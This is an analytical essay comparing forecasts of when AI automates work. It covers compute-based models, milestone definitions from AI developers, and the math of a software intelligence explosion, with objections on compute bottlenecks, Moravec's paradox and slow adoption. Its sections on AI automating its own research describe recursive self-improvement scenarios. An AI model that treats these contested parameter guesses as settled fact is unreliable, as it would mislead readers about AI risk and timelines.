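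Economics might supply a real boundary. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall long before AI can do everything. In the simplest case, capital K and labour L are fixed, and one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Once the automated share of tasks passes K/(K + L), labour is no longer scarce, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. With three units of capital for every unit of labour, this happens at 75%. The boundary does not occur at a fixed number of FLOP, because investment adds to K and so raises it. Two countries with the same AI could therefore be on opposite sides of it.

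### What a single line of tasks leaves out

*GATE* does not model data separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the model's timelines too optimistic, because a shortage of good data could slow AI progress even if compute were plentiful. The problem may be worst for work that involves handling objects, where data is expensive to collect.

The model also does not distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks. It places tiling a bathroom and auditing a bank on the same line, although a digital worker needs a robot only for the tiling. Epoch AI thinks this omission is likely to be especially important, because AI has progressed much more slowly in the physical world. Epoch AI left the distinction out partly because nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or what it takes for robots to do them.

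A more basic difficulty for identifying stages is that Epoch AI does not say where tasks such as data entry, plumbing or scientific research fall on the line. In the model, AI automates tasks in order of their compute requirements, but someone would have to measure those requirements before using the model to predict that clerical work will be automated before science.

Effective compute may also be too coarse a measure. Epoch AI points out that some advances make existing abilities cheaper, while others make new ones possible. For example, a company can train a small model to imitate a large one, which makes the large model's abilities cheaper to use but adds little to what AI as a whole can do. Counting both kinds of advance as effective compute could make the predicted date for reaching a threshold years too early or too late.

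Research cited by Epoch AI suggests that delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs larger than 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. That range is in ordinary FLOP, whereas T is in effective FLOP. The model's default settings cap software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, and inference can contribute a further factor of 316. Dividing 10^36.5 effective FLOP by both factors gives a training run of 10^30 ordinary FLOP, which is within that range.

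The default settings already look doubtful. They imply that AI takes on almost no new tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5. The largest training run at the start of 2025 was about 5 × 10^25, or a little over 10^28 with as much inference as the model allows. Yet later that year GPT-5 was completing many programming tasks of an hour or more. A defender of the settings could answer that programming is too small a part of the world's work to change f much, or could accept a wider gap. An optional part of GATE handles such evidence sensibly. It starts with several possible curves, compares them with the automation that has occurred at each level of compute, and discards those that do not fit. Somebody would have to measure f before using this method with real data.

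### The case for less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who worked at the drug company GSK and at OpenAI, used compute and energy requirements to estimate a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. They defined this as AI that companies have deployed on a large scale and that does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, their figure for the cost of human labour. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

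| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause a long delay | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
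| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest probability comes from a revision of Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a neuron is about a thousand times more complex than Cotra assumed, since it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one. They multiply the estimate by about another 100 because neurons also compute when they do not fire. Together these changes raise the estimate to between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP per second.

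Training at that rate for 30 years would take about 10^30 FLOP, and another method gives nearly 10^35. Both figures are below GATE's central estimate of 10^36.5, so the pessimism is about the cost of running the system rather than training it. Matching the brain's computation would take between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost would have to fall by about five orders of magnitude to reach $25.

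Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better chips to provide one or two of the five. Electricity would be a harder limit. At 2023 efficiency, a million H100s would use about $100,000 of power an hour, and 100 million systems of that size would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They concluded that if cheap AGI arrived by 2043, the reason would almost certainly be that it needed far less compute than a brain. They had no strong view on how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly from less than a ten-thousandth of a brain's compute to more than 10,000 times a brain's compute.

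Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any list of ten uncertain conditions will produce a low overall probability. They tried to make each probability conditional on the others, but the fifth does not seem to account fully for the third. It treats needing fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers as equally likely as needing more than a billion, even though AI that has met the third condition must already be cheap to run. Their reason is that training could still require enormous compute.

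Three years later, some of their premises have held up much better than others:

- **Algorithms.** They wrote that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side". This looks wrong for mathematics and programming, given the theorems AI has since proved, but in 2025 it still held for long-term memory.
- **Learning.** They doubted that AI could avoid the years of step-by-step practice that people need. In code and mathematics it largely has, because a computer can check a huge number of attempts at once. In physical work the point still has force. As they put it, an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés in turn, improving the recipe each time, will take as long as a human one.
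- **Running costs.** For desk work, the brain now looks like a poor guide. Companies serve large numbers of customers at once with models that can do hours of expert programming, which would be impossible if each copy needed 100,000 H100s. These models still have serious gaps, and filling them could be expensive.
- **Chips and investment.** They expected compute per dollar to grow by no more than about 27% a year, and considered 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales an aggressive assumption. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, compute per dollar and spending on hardware are both growing much faster than that, though neither rate is certain to last until 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have so far been right that nothing would replace the silicon transistor.
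- **Robots.** They called robots much worse than human bodies, and METR's coffee-making test suggests that this was still true in early 2026.

It is too early to judge the last five conditions, which cover the whole period to 2043.

The three conditions on algorithms, learning and running costs rest on the premises that have held up worst. If all three conditions were certain to be met, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to 10%. Dropping the condition on robots as well, because AGI in the sense of cognitive work does not need them, would raise it to 17%. Most of the remaining doubt would then come from the production of chips and power and the risk of regulation or war, rather than from how much compute a mind requires.

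## View three: the automation of AI research is the decisive stage

A third group of forecasters thinks the stage at which AI can do AI research matters more than all the others. Automating AI research would bring better AI sooner, and the better AI could then do more research. Automating accountancy would make accounts cheaper but would not create this feedback. If the feedback is strong enough, a forecaster needs to predict the date of this stage alone, because the others will follow soon after it.

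*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation that states this view strongly. According to it, robotics may take longer to develop, and regulation may slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but once AI can automate AI research, "that's enough", because millions of automated researchers would then solve any remaining obstacles to automating everything else.

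Some of those problems also keep AI's scores down on other scales. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo names learning on the job and data efficiency as the two most plausible limits of current methods. He suspects that AI could automate nearly all AI research without overcoming either, for instance by pooling what a large fleet of working agents learns. Automated researchers might then soon overcome both limits.

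*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving its software, designing better chips and producing more of them. The classic scenario relies on software alone. It is also the fastest, because a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

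### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project largely drops the term AGI and uses more precise milestones instead. The table lists the four main ones in order.

| Milestone | In short | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replaces an AI company's entire coding staff | Working without human coders, the AI would be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. It may use 5% of the company's compute. |
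| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Makes the company's human researchers obsolete | The AI passes the AC test, and its research taste equals that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher. It may use 1% of the company's compute for this. |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. |
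| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI could do those same jobs so well that its lead over the best person is twice the best person's lead over the median professional. |

The first two milestones differ in research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder lets a company carry out experiments faster, but people may still have to decide which ones are worth running.

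Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a simpler version of the second test in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. They now expect a company to reach this point in 2027.

A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of the remote jobs using half of the country's AI compute. It does not have to do all of them at once, since there may not be enough chips. This requirement rules out a system that could do any job in principle but costs too much to run, which is the kind of system Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected.

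To count as superintelligent, a system must lead the best person at a job by twice as much as that person leads the median, measured in standard deviations. If the best person is three standard deviations above the median, the system has to be nine above. No human population is large enough to contain anyone at that level, so an evaluator would have no one to compare the system with. The project also uses this rule for another milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, which has to meet it only in AI research.

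### OpenAI's goals and Anthropic's threshold

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. The human direction is an important part of the definition, because over the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

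OpenAI's second goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under human supervision, it would advance deep learning and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), so each version could help improve the next. OpenAI gives no measurable test for this goal, so the company could announce success in 2028 with a system that still depends on people for research taste and is well short of a superhuman AI researcher.

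Anthropic's threshold is part of the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its models reach the threshold if either of two conditions holds:

- **Replacement.** The models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and also at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

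Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, which multiplies effective compute by nine. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress. Doubling the overall rate is therefore much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in April to make clear that it meant the overall rate.

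Either of Anthropic's conditions could hold without the other. A model that replaced every researcher at five times the cost might not speed up research at all, while a company could double its rate of progress with people still making all the important choices. Replacement is also an easier test to pass than the superhuman AI researcher test, because the AI only has to match the existing staff.

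A company can look for the acceleration condition in its records, but someone still has to judge how much of any speed-up came from automation and how much from extra chips or staff. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that such decisions had become harder and more subjective than it would like. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an "early warning threshold".

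### When progress accelerates

When AI helps with AI research, each improvement speeds up work on the next. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones need more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

Let S be software efficiency, here the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. In suitable units,

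S = E^r,

where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double efficiency once.

While people do the research, the supply of effort depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, the supply depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Each time S doubles, research therefore goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of S requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the work involved also grows by that factor from one doubling to the next. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in speed gives

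b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1),

where b is the length of each doubling as a multiple of the one before. When r is above 1, b is below 1 and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, b is above 1 and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

The table follows three doublings, assuming that the first takes 12 months. Speed and effort are relative to the first round.

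| Round | Research speed at the start | Effort needed if r = 2 | Time if r = 2 | Effort needed if r = 0.5 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 8.5 months | 4 | 24 months |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 months | 16 | 48 months |

Software becomes eight times as efficient in both cases, but this takes a little over two years in one and seven in the other. If r stayed at 2, the rounds would keep shrinking, and infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that this hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In finite systems, obstacles usually slow growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. In the formula, r would fall as researchers used up the available improvements.

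Progress would continue even if r were below 1, because companies would still be adding chips. The switch from human to automated research could itself produce a large, one-time speedup.

Forecasters disagree about whether r is above or below 1. The AI Futures Project's earlier model, published with its scenario *AI 2027*, used values of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points, so each doubling took between 64% and 78% as long as the last. Its 2025 model focuses on whether better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed take less time than the last, assuming no extra compute, no further gains in coding and no ultimate limits to intelligence. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, equivalent to an r of about 0.8. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as quickly as in the earlier model.

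These results depend heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves, and there is little direct evidence about this. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, sets this parameter at 3.0, while a colleague there sets it at 2.1. Lowering Kokotajlo's figure to 2.1 while keeping his other estimates lengthens the period from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The project acknowledges that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses, and anyone can change them on its website.

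### Links in the loop

The simple formula takes for granted that better AI always supplies proportionally more research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links, each of which could be weak:

1. Better models supply more research labour.
2. More research labour produces more total research effort.
3. More total research effort produces better models.

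The strengths of the links in the feedback loop multiply. Suppose a 1% gain in software efficiency adds a% to research labour, and 1% more labour adds c% to total effort. Progress accelerates only if r × a × c is above 1. With r at 1.5 and a at 1, for example, progress accelerates if c is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6.

The first link now looks much stronger than Davidson used to think, because a moderate improvement in models has recently led to a large increase in useful research labour. Until automation is complete, though, the tasks that AI cannot do will limit the gain. If AI did 80% of a project's work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, the project would finish only five times as fast. OpenAI therefore expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

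Davidson thinks the third link, which r describes, is slightly stronger than it used to seem. Part of the recent speed-up in AI progress came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, which produced unusually large gains for the effort invested. Evidence against the first link therefore supports the third, because if automation did not cause the speed-up, each unit of research effort must have achieved more than expected.

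Davidson is least sure of the second link, from labour to total effort, because research also needs compute. Davidson says the loop "could go either way", and is less confident of runaway progress than Lifland and colleagues are. Even without runaway progress, Davidson expects AI to progress two to three times faster once it does all AI research.

### The objection that experiments need compute

AI research is largely experimental. A team has to train models with a new method to find out whether it works, and training needs chips. Ten thousand brilliant researchers sharing one chip would spend nearly all their time waiting for it. Ideas also get harder to find, so a company with a fixed number of chips might need more and more experiments for each improvement, without the chips to run them.

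Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote, puts this objection into a formula that economists use for production:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and α sets their relative importance. Today's values of Y, K and L are all 1. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero, the pace has a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed. The table gives the pace for four values of ρ when compute stays fixed and α is 0.5, as Davidson assumes.

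| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a limit this strong would end any software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With a ρ of −1, an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could only double the pace of progress.

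Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research:

- **Range.** The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could increase it many thousandfold, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.
- **Quality.** The studies measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers who took part in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.
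- **Reorganisation.** Over longer periods, estimates of ρ are closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new methods that suit the inputs they have. A factory may need years to do this, but fast-thinking AI might need only days or weeks.
- **Cheaper experiments.** More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments would grow even if the supply of chips did not.
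- **Other routes.** Researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small ones or build better tools around existing models. Compute would have to limit all of these routes to block progress.

One objection to the argument about smaller experiments is that they may not show how a method will work in a very large model. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so companies could run fewer experiments close to the largest scale, but algorithms kept improving. This is some evidence against the objection, but total compute was rising quickly throughout that decade. Nobody has observed years of progress with a fixed supply of chips, which is the case in dispute. Davidson has since acknowledged that some of the best algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case researchers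 with a fixed supply of chips could not benefit from them.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling below tenfold seems implausible given how much a company could do with unlimited expert labour. A sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Davidson also argues that the choice of value within this range matters little in the early stages, but with 1,000 times the labour, progress is three times as fast at a ρ of 0 as at −0.2.

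The value of α also matters, although it gets less attention. It represents how much extra compute would speed up progress today, compared with extra labour. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 32 if α is 0.25 but only about 2 if α is 0.75. Two people who agree on how well labour can replace compute can therefore still expect very different ceilings if they disagree about which is scarcer now.

Recent events have ruled out only the most severe limits. Davidson notes that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed although compute has not been growing any faster, which would hardly be possible under a ceiling of 2. A doubling is well within the ceiling of 5.7 that corresponds to Epoch AI's figure, so it is not evidence against the milder limits that Davidson always considered more plausible.

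In 2025 Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, allowing for limits on compute. Davidson defined this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. At the threefold annual improvement in algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same gain would take more than ten years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers smaller accelerations more likely. It estimates that over one year AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as usual and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

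### Why AI research could come before routine physical work

Unlike hotel cleaners, AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. They write code, run it and read the results, and they can often measure within hours whether an idea has worked. AI developers also know this job better than any other and have the most to gain from automating it. Anthropic applies its threshold to AI research first partly because the field probably suits AI's current strengths.

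On this view, AI could fully automate a well-paid job that takes years of training long before a low-paid job that takes a week to learn. None of the AI Futures Project's milestones requires physical work. The test for TED-AI covers only remote jobs, and an AI could meet the definition of superintelligence even if no robot could yet change a bed.

The claim that everything else would then follow quickly is weaker for physical work than for office work. An automated researcher might design a better controller for a robot's hand in an afternoon, but a factory would still have to make the hands, and some of the testing would have to be done with physical objects in real time. The AI Futures Project's model omits the automation of hardware research and production, although its forecasters expect both to speed up the later stages.

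The step from AI research to other office work is also uncertain. The project's model converts ability in AI research into general ability, using a method the project describes as very rough. Automating AI research would speed up the later stages only if the methods it discovered also worked on tasks where no computer can check the answer, such as managing a school or settling a dispute between neighbours.

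## View four: there is no fixed sequence from routine labour to science

The fourth group of forecasters has three main arguments against a single sequence from routine labour to science. The first is that manual work is harder for machines than mathematics, which nearly reverses the usual order. The second is that the economy changes much more slowly than the technology, so a list of AI's abilities is a poor guide to when jobs will change. The third is that most of AI's value will come from ordinary jobs rather than research. The people who make these arguments disagree with one another, and some of the best criticism comes from within the group.

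### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, since animals have had up to a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at the older skills that they don't notice how hard those skills are.

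Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, finds this explanation incomplete because communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Communication meets this condition less well, because talking well is of little use to an animal if the rest of its species can't understand it.

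Erdil estimates that human DNA contains about 400 megabytes of information and the brain about 100 terabytes. On this argument, the genome is too small for evolution to have written skills directly into the brain, but evolution could have improved how the brain learns them. Today's leading AI models use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. It is most likely to have them for skills that are both evolutionarily old and vital to survival.

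Erdil derives a forecasting rule from this. People differ little in skills that evolution has perfected, so AI should automate a task early if the best people are far better at it than the median person with the same training. Erdil expected AI to automate the reasoning parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, novel-writing and parts of senior management. It would take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs demand less dexterity. AI has since progressed in mathematics and programming much as Erdil predicted.

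However, this rule replaces one sequence with another. Forecasters such as Korinek and Suh, who rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them, can accept the whole rule and put plumbing at the end of their ranking.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a more damaging criticism, that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers like to discuss football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is the reverse. They seldom mention noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, or picking hit songs, which is hard for both. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will seem to confirm the paradox whether or not it is true.

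Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Then, around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that largely dated from the 1980s. Narayanan argues that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so the paradox is no guarantee that plumbers' jobs are safe from automation. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for AI outside closed domains such as chess, because open-ended problems require common sense.

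The sampling objection applies less to Erdil's version, because anyone could measure how much people vary at a random set of tasks and then see which ones AI learns first. Erdil calls it speculative and recommends using it as one signal among many. In another newsletter for Epoch AI, Erdil recalls a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, who assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency. New machine learning methods overturned that assumption, and they could also overturn a forecast based on evolution.

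### Bottleneck work and the cost of physical tasks

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, asks which work AI would end up doing if it could do all of it at some cost. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute that replaces one unit of labour. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every kind of work. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines.

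The model then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work or its marginal value does too. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price does not soar.

If compute keeps growing, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI produced more and more energy while people made all the deliveries. The shortage of deliveries would hold back the economy, and an extra delivery would become so valuable that it would be worth moving some compute to deliveries, however high their α. Supplementary work can stay with people, because once the economy has enough of it, there is no reason to use scarce compute for more.

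Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include growing food, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists. A typical series of stages puts hospitality and customer support in the first stage and science in the last, but in Restrepo's model AI is certain to take on science and might never take on customer support. Restrepo stresses that the examples are only illustrative, since the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what people come to want.

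The order of automation depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, AI takes over each type of worker's tasks in order of α, much as in GATE, and wages change gradually. If algorithms are scarce, AI takes over each task as soon as someone discovers how, and wages can rise or fall suddenly. Researchers may not discover the least compute-intensive algorithms first, so a forecaster who knew every α could still get the order wrong.

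*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends the model by giving physical tasks a much higher α than cognitive ones. If α is infinite for some essential physical task, people keep a fixed share of the economy's income permanently. If it is only very large, they keep that share until there is enough compute to automate the task.

Bara illustrates the second case with an economy in which cognitive and physical work matter equally. Replacing an hour of human labour takes 10^14 FLOP for cognitive work and 10^21 for physical work. There are 10^9 hours of labour a year, and compute starts at 10^22 FLOP a year and grows by about 22% annually. AI can take over a type of work once total compute reaches αL, which happens after

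t = ln(αL/Q₀) / g

years, where Q₀ is the compute at the start and g is its continuous growth rate, here 0.2. Cognitive work needs 10^23 FLOP a year, ten times the initial compute, so AI takes it over after 11.5 years. Physical work needs 10^30, or 100 million times the initial compute, which takes 92 years. Labour's share of income falls from all of it to half at the first date, and to nothing by the second.

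Compute has been growing much faster than 22% a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on hardware alone grows 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, g is 0.92, and AI takes over cognitive work after about 2.5 years and physical work after 20, which shrinks the gap between the two from 81 years to 18.

The inputs are too weakly supported for any of these dates to serve as a forecast. Bara cites Erdil for the compute that robots need, but Erdil's newsletter gives no such figure, only an estimate of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the brain. Bara's figure of 10^21 FLOP an hour is 28 times the top of that range, so the robot uses far more computation to fold a towel than a person's whole brain does. Using the top of Erdil's range instead would bring the physical date forward by 17 years at Bara's growth rate, or by less than four at the faster rate.

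Bara gives the world's initial AI capacity as 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but then uses the same number per year. A year has more than 30 million seconds, so the example starts with far too little compute. Its labour supply is also tiny, at about 500,000 full-time workers. The table shows the results with GATE's estimate of 10^28 FLOP a year for the world's inference compute and a workforce of 500 million.

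| Assumptions | Cognitive work, 22% growth | Physical work, 22% growth | Cognitive work, 2.5-fold growth | Physical work, 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bara's figures | 11.5 years | 92 years | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 10^28 FLOP a year at the start | Immediately | 23 years | Immediately | 5 years |
| 500 million workers | 46 years | 127 years | 10 years | 28 years |
| Both changes | Immediately | 58 years | Immediately | 13 years |

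With the larger initial compute, AI should already have taken over all cognitive work in 2025, but it had not. Either an hour of office work takes much more than 10^14 FLOP, or compute was not what held automation back. The example also keeps both compute requirements constant, although better algorithms reduce them every year.

The claim that automating some tasks would take infinite resources is harder to defend than the claim that it would take very large ones. The brain's computing power is finite, so any permanent barrier would have to come from something other than computing power, such as energy or the machinery itself. Bara mentions energy and the need to act in real time but does not show that either rules out automating any particular task. Restrepo responds to claims that only people can do certain work by arguing that enough compute can make up for any shortcoming, although it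 may cost too much to be worthwhile.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a perfect forecast of what AI can do may be little help in predicting when jobs will change. They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and adoption, when people and firms decide to use those products. Each has its own limits on speed, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term does not imply a small effect.

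*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) applies the argument to AI companies' own milestones. It distinguishes AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, none of which implies any of the others. For example, a system might build its own successor by trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that worked. The successor could be faster and cheaper without being any more creative. And a cancer drug designed by a superintelligent system would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

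Narayanan thinks that today's models could transform the economy without getting any better, but firms would first have to connect them to existing systems and supply knowledge that their staff have never written down, and governments would have to change regulations. Narayanan expects this to take a couple of decades. If so, a forecaster who knew exactly when AI would reach each capability stage still wouldn't know when any occupation would shrink.

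Reliability is another obstacle, and Narayanan's team has tried to measure it separately from ability. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same tasks, which a firm could then safely give it, or it might fail at any of them. The score does not show which is true, and neither does a time horizon. The team measured this consistency, along with whether agents still worked when their surroundings changed slightly, detected their own failures, and avoided irreversible damage. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

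Automating the part of a job that looks hardest may also change the whole job less than expected. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging was about a third of the work. If AI did it instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers would finish their projects only 1.5 times as fast.

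In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the most recent statement of this view, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They also see a growing gap between tasks a computer can mark and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They think the obstacles can change, since regulators might, for instance, allow more drug testing by computer simulation. The original essay's timescale of decades therefore depends partly on what institutions choose to do.

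The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the whole dispute is about whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can. If it will, no jobs will be left for people, almost by definition. Developers could get there by paying people to record themselves doing each remaining task and training the next model on the recordings, and investors are putting a lot of money into robots for physical tasks. This is a reasonable argument about where AI is heading, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how long it will take to get there.

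A better reply would be that much of the delay is work, such as connecting systems, writing down what the staff know and redesigning procedures, and AI that could do this work would speed up its own adoption. Laws, clinical trials and customers' distrust would still slow it down. Adoption should also be quickest inside the AI companies, which need nobody's permission to use the technology on their own research, and the third view depends on quick adoption only there. Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously and applies the framework only to the period before any such break with the past, but he denies that even self-improving AI would suddenly put everyone out of work.

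### Broad automation before research

The third argument is that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, rather than from research and development (R&D). Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), while many leaders of AI companies expect AI to change the world mainly by speeding up science. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public and private R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of known methods.

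They then compare the returns to labour and R&D. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which is probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Even if research caused all productivity growth not due to extra equipment, which they consider an unsupported assumption, its effect would be only half that of labour. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research staff. Automating work outside research should therefore be more valuable than automating research.

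Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took the 14 tasks that an American government survey lists for medical scientists and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning, including writing and coding. Only six do, including just one of the five most important. The other eight involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. They expect AI to automate a large share of the workforce before it fully takes over research, because AI that could do all these tasks could also do most ordinary jobs.

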